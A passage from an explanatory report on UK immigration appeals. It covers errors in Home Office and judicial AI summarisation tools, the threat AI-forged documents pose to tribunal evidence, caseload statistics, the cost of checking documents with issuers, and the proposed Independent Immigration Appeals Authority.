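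Mistakes by the two sets of tools could also reinforce each other. Suppose the Home Office's summary and the refusal letter both omit the telephone call to the woman's husband. If Copilot takes the disputed issues from that letter, it may list "whether the police would protect her" without mentioning the call. Checking the decision against that list would not reveal the omission, but checking it against the interview transcript might.

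A bundle summary can also make forged evidence look more credible. A timeline of Behar Gjini's bundle might have listed the lost passport in February 2023 and the house purchase in December 2021 as facts. The judge would still have to check the documents themselves.

### What an appellant or judge can check

The policy that a refusal letter cites is the easiest thing to check. Anyone can search GOV.UK for a CPIN by country and date, then read the passage the letter relies on. An older note may be missing from the current list because the Home Office has replaced it. In that case, the appellant can ask the Home Office for a copy, and a judge can direct it to produce one. If an important claim in the note depends on a single source, that source is worth checking too, because three of the Colombia sources might have failed such a check.

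Errors in the AI summary of an asylum interview are harder to detect, because the claimant does not normally have the summary. They can still compare the transcript with the refusal letter, looking for facts they never stated and important answers the letter leaves out. If the letter says a woman "did not approach the authorities" but she described two visits to a police station in her answer to question 64, she can quote that answer. If there are several such mistakes, a judge might direct the Home Office to disclose the summary, which would show whether the mistakes began there or with the caseworker.

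Appellants can also ask the Home Office in writing whether it used either tool in their case and which documents the search tool returned. The date of the refusal helps indicate whether a tool was used, since the search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Even if the Home Office says it did not use AI, a caseworker may still have used a public chatbot.

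Ignoring important evidence can be an error of law, whether or not the judge used Copilot. An appellant who suspects that a judge relied on a poor summary therefore has a stronger ground of appeal if they can name the document the judge missed and explain how it could have changed the result than if they can show only that the judge used Copilot.

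## How large the threat is

Forgeries could pose an "existential" threat, in the Upper Tribunal's sense, by winning so many appeals that success no longer suggested a true claim. Such a threat could also come from judges distrusting documents so much that honest appellants could not prove anything with them.

AI-generated evidence could do a good deal of harm without being an existential threat. If forgers won a few hundred more appeals a year, it would be unfair to everyone who told the truth, but judges would still be getting most cases right. The threat would be existential only if AI made documents close to worthless as evidence in a large share of appeals.

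### How a genuine document could stop helping

A bank statement helps a judge because people with a true case can usually get one and people with an invented case usually cannot. The argument for the tribunal's phrase "existential threat" is that AI removes this difference.

Suppose 100 appellants say they lived in the UK in 2020, 30 of them are telling the truth, and they have little evidence apart from bank statements. Of the 30 who are telling the truth, 27 have a statement to prove it. Of the 70 who are lying, 7 know somebody who can forge a convincing one. That makes 34 appellants with convincing statements, 27 of whom are honest, so when a judge sees such a statement, there is a 79% chance that the appellant is telling the truth.

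Now suppose that new software lets 42 of the 70 produce an equally convincing statement. The judge is then dealing with one of 69 people, of whom still only 27 are honest. The chance that the person is honest has fallen to 39%, which is not enough on the balance of probabilities, so the honest 27 now lose even though their statements have not changed.

These numbers are invented, and real appellants usually have more than one document. But forgers can add documents too, and an honest person cannot make a real statement look more genuine than a good fake. Many detectors do little better than guessing on edited digital files, so detection software does not solve the problem either.

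Checking statements with the bank solves most of this problem. If the bank confirms 26 of the 27 genuine statements and wrongly confirms one of the 42 false ones, 27 people have a confirmed statement and 26 of them are honest. The case for calling the threat "existential" therefore depends on how often statements are not checked with the bank.

That could happen often if enquiries take much more time and money than forgeries. It is especially likely in a paper determination where the Home Office has not seen the evidence. The rule that disputes about credibility need a hearing gives little protection there, because nobody has raised a dispute.

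### The size of the caseload

The latest quarterly figures for the First-tier Tribunal's immigration chamber are in the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), published in September.

| | April to June 2026 | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| New appeals | 22,000 | Down 21% |
| Appeals closed | 17,000 | Up 30% |
| Appeals open at the end of June | 156,000 | Up 48% |
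| Average time to close an appeal | 65 weeks | 13 weeks longer |

Judges decided about 7,500 appeals, or 45% of those that closed. One side or the other withdrew 29%, the tribunal struck out 17% because the appellant had not paid the fee, and the remaining 9% were invalid or late. Judges allowed 38% of the appeals they decided, though the success rate varied by type of appeal.

| Type of appeal | Share of new appeals | Share allowed when a judge decided | Average time to close |
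|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum and protection | 53% | 39% | 72 weeks |
| Human rights | 17% | 42% | 74 weeks |
| EEA free movement | 29% | 26% | 48 weeks |

The bulletin has no separate figure for the EU Settlement Scheme. The nearest category is EEA free movement, with about 6,400 new appeals in the quarter. The EEA, or European Economic Area, is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Free movement to the UK ended with the transition period, so most of these appeals are probably about the Settlement Scheme.

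The bulletin also combines appeals that judges decided at a hearing with those they decided on the papers, so readers cannot use it to check the claim that judges decide many appeals on the papers.

Some appellants may have their appeals decided on the papers without understanding the choice between that and an oral hearing. Advisers, representatives and a judge who contributed to a review of the tribunals' digital services reported that unrepresented appellants were not told how the two differ. The Administrative Justice Council, which advises on the tribunal system, published the review in March 2026, and EIN's *Review of digital reform of tribunals highlights challenges* reproduces its section on immigration.

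The backlog of asylum appeals grew quickly for reasons other than AI forgery. Open appeals rose from 6,319 in June 2022 to 87,450 in March 2026, according to the government's *How many people are in the UK asylum system*. New asylum appeals began to rise steeply in late 2023, which the Ministry of Justice attributes to the Home Office's effort to clear old asylum claims, since more decisions produce more refusals and more appeals. The *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* for October to December shows that new immigration appeals of all kinds had reached their highest level since 2011/12 by the end of 2025.

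There were 90,341 open asylum appeals at the end of June, more than 17 times the number at the start of the decade, according to *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (Jones, 2026). Eastern Eye's article about Copilot gave a much higher figure of 104,400, so the two may count different things.

The number of open appeals has recently stopped rising. Monthly figures from the courts service, HMCTS (2026), show 6,178 new immigration appeals in July 2026, down from 11,247 a year earlier. The tribunal closed 6,612 that month, leaving 154,571 open. It was the first time in the thirteen months covered that the tribunal had closed more appeals than it received. Closing the remaining appeals at July's rate would take almost two years, even if nobody lodged another.

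### How common false documents are

None of these figures shows how many documents were false. The quarterly bulletin records whether an appeal succeeded but not what the judge thought of the evidence. It therefore lists an appeal won with an undetected forgery simply as allowed, and one lost because the judge wrongly disbelieved an honest appellant simply as dismissed.

Judges allowed 26% of the EEA free movement appeals they decided, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone with a chatbot can win one. But the rate also depends on how many weak cases people bring, so a rise in hopeless claims could hide a rise in successful forgeries.

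The known clusters show only the minimum size of the problem. They include the ten appeals in October, 25 visit visa claims connected with Zyba Law and 12 brought by Globe Path. The 37 visa claims were judicial reviews, which are a much smaller part of the tribunal's work than appeals, with 840 new cases in April to June 2026. They were discovered because different people's papers were alike, so a more careful forger, or one whose customers' files went to different judges, might still be undetected.

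A random sample could show how common false evidence is, which the 100 incidents Lee has collected cannot. The Home Office could choose 400 bank statements at random from appeals that judges had allowed and ask the banks whether each was genuine. This would measure the most worrying forgeries, those that had already worked. If 12 were false, the rate among all bank statements in allowed appeals would probably be between 2% and 5%. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether the rate was rising, but not whether AI was the cause.

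### What it would cost to check

The hours needed for outside checks depend on three numbers:

hours of checking = open appeals × share that need a check × hours per check

There were 154,571 open appeals at the end of July. The other inputs to this estimate are assumptions. If 10% of those appeals contain a document that an official should confirm with a bank, registry or other issuer, officials would have to make 15,457 checks. At four hours per check, including writing the report, this would take about 61,800 hours, or a year's work for 41 officials if each can spend 1,500 hours a year on it.

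The table shows how many officials would be needed for a year under other assumptions.

| Share of appeals needing a check | 1 hour per check | 4 hours per check | 12 hours per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 8 | 25 |
| 10% | 10 | 41 | 124 |
| 30% | 31 | 124 | 371 |

The highest result in the table is about 180 times the lowest, so anyone who says checking is impossible or easy is relying mostly on their own assumptions. The table also assumes only one check per appeal. With five checks, matching the five false items in Behar Gjini's bundle, the middle figure rises from 41 officials to 206.

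Keeping up with new appeals would take fewer people than clearing the backlog. Under the same middle assumptions, about 20 officials could keep pace with July's 6,178 new appeals. Even checking one document in every new EEA free movement appeal, at four hours each, would take only about 68 officials. That is a real expense, but a government department could afford it.

Judges' time may be harder to find. If suspicion about documents led to an extra half-day hearing in 3,000 appeals, judges would need to sit for 1,500 more days, about 9% more than the 17,000 days they sat in 2025/26. The tribunal's legal officers, who handle routine case management, are also stretched. One team told the Administrative Justice Council's review that it had 19,000 outstanding tasks and 20 staff, or 950 each.

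An official checking a document might spend an hour writing to a registry in Ghana and then wait four months for its reply. Appeals take an average of 65 weeks to close, so there is usually time for this if the Home Office receives the document near the start, but not if it arrives five days before the hearing. Requiring people to serve evidence early would therefore do more to help officials check it than making every appeal longer.

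A new deadline will leave less time for enquiries in some cases. Since 12 August 2026, a 24-week timeframe has applied to certain First-tier appeals, including those of people receiving asylum accommodation, according to *decision times for immigration and asylum appeals* (2026) by the Greater Manchester Immigration Aid Unit (GMIAU), a legal charity. That is a third of the current average for asylum appeals. A four-month enquiry could still fit, but it would leave little time for the appellant to respond or for anyone to ask a second question.

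### Reasons to doubt the word "existential"

The tribunal chose ten appeals that already looked abusive, so they are weak evidence about the other 156,000. The tribunal did not claim the ten were typical, but a reader could easily assume so.

Fraud is also older than generative AI, as *Tanveer Ahmed* and the English-test cases show. According to its *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions*, the Home Office began investigating abuse in educational institutions as early as 2010, four years before the English-test scandal. Tribunals could still decide the cases that followed, though some innocent students may have lost.

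That is only partly reassuring, because one company held all the test recordings. No single organisation could search bank statements, tenancy agreements and foreign birth certificates in the same way. A similar number of AI forgeries, spread across hundreds of issuers, would take far more work to find.

Most of the failures judges have described were failures to serve and examine evidence. In Gjini's case, ordinary enquiries were enough once the Home Office had time to make them.

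Some of those failures come from the tribunal's systems. The Administrative Justice Council's review found problems with which documents users can see on MyHMCTS, the online case system. Legal officers told the review that they did not know what unrepresented appellants see on their version of the site, and that they had asked for screenshots repeatedly over several years without receiving them. Judges often get several successive bundles that do not match. An appellant can therefore fail to serve a document without realising it, or dishonestly use the confusion as an excuse.

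Fixing this would help against forgers whatever software they use. AI still matters, because an old weakness does more damage when more people can exploit it. Suppose the Home Office misses ten false certificates a year because nobody sent them to it. If forging a certificate takes two minutes and costs nothing, the same gap might let through a thousand.

"Capable of posing" an existential threat is therefore a reasonable description. Cheap forgeries could leave the tribunal unable to trust documents, but only if the Home Office and judges keep missing checks they could make. There is no evidence that this has happened across the system, though without a count of false documents nobody could show that it had not begun.

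### The plan to replace the tribunal

The government's Immigration and Asylum Bill would replace the First-tier Tribunal's immigration chamber, which the warning was meant to protect, with an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. The authority would hear first appeals against Home Office decisions and applications for immigration bail, according to EIN's *Amnesty UK warns Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny*. Ministers were about to present the bill to Parliament in early July, So (2026) reports in *Lawyers slam UK government’s pitch to establish a non-judge body*. It was still a bill when EIN wrote about it on 8 October. The authority is due to start hearing appeals in 2027.

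Adjudicators would make the decisions instead of judges. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, described them as "professionally trained and independently appointed" and compared them to magistrates, the volunteers who deal with most criminal cases in England and Wales with help from a legal adviser. The stated reasons include reducing the backlog and letting the Home Office remove more people from the UK more quickly. The bill would also require migrants to raise all their claims at once.

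The 65-week average is an obvious reason to recruit more people to decide appeals. If the authority could recruit adjudicators faster than the tribunal can recruit judges, it might also hold more hearings, where someone can question an appellant about a doubtful document.

Amnesty International UK objects to who the adjudicators would be and who would appoint them. The adjudicators might not need legal qualifications or experience, although the authority would give them training and legal support. The home secretary would have a role in appointing the authority's senior officials and, indirectly, the adjudicators. At present the home secretary does not appoint, train or oversee the judges. Amnesty also points out that faster removals and a smaller backlog are the Home Office's own objectives.

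Lawyers' groups have been just as critical. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, wants the government to drop the plan, and the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association called it an "attack on justice and the rule of law". Enny Choudhury, legal director of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, doubts that it would save time, and expects adjudicators to struggle with complex cases, leading to mistakes and further appeals. A medical report on a torture victim can take six months or more, so an appeal decided sooner may lack decisive evidence.

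Cases about false documents would test both sides' arguments. An adjudicator would have to distinguish an unreliable document from a forged one, then decide whether the appellant knew. Legally trained judges already get this wrong, as one did when he treated Nicholas Kofi Afrane's supporting papers as forged, though the Home Office had never alleged forgery. Good training might prevent that mistake, but it would not answer Amnesty's point about independence, which is strongest in these cases because the Home Office makes the accusation.

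None of the arguments reported in So's and EIN's articles relies on the Upper Tribunal's warning about AI. So's article appeared three months before Rose reported the warning, and EIN's the day before.
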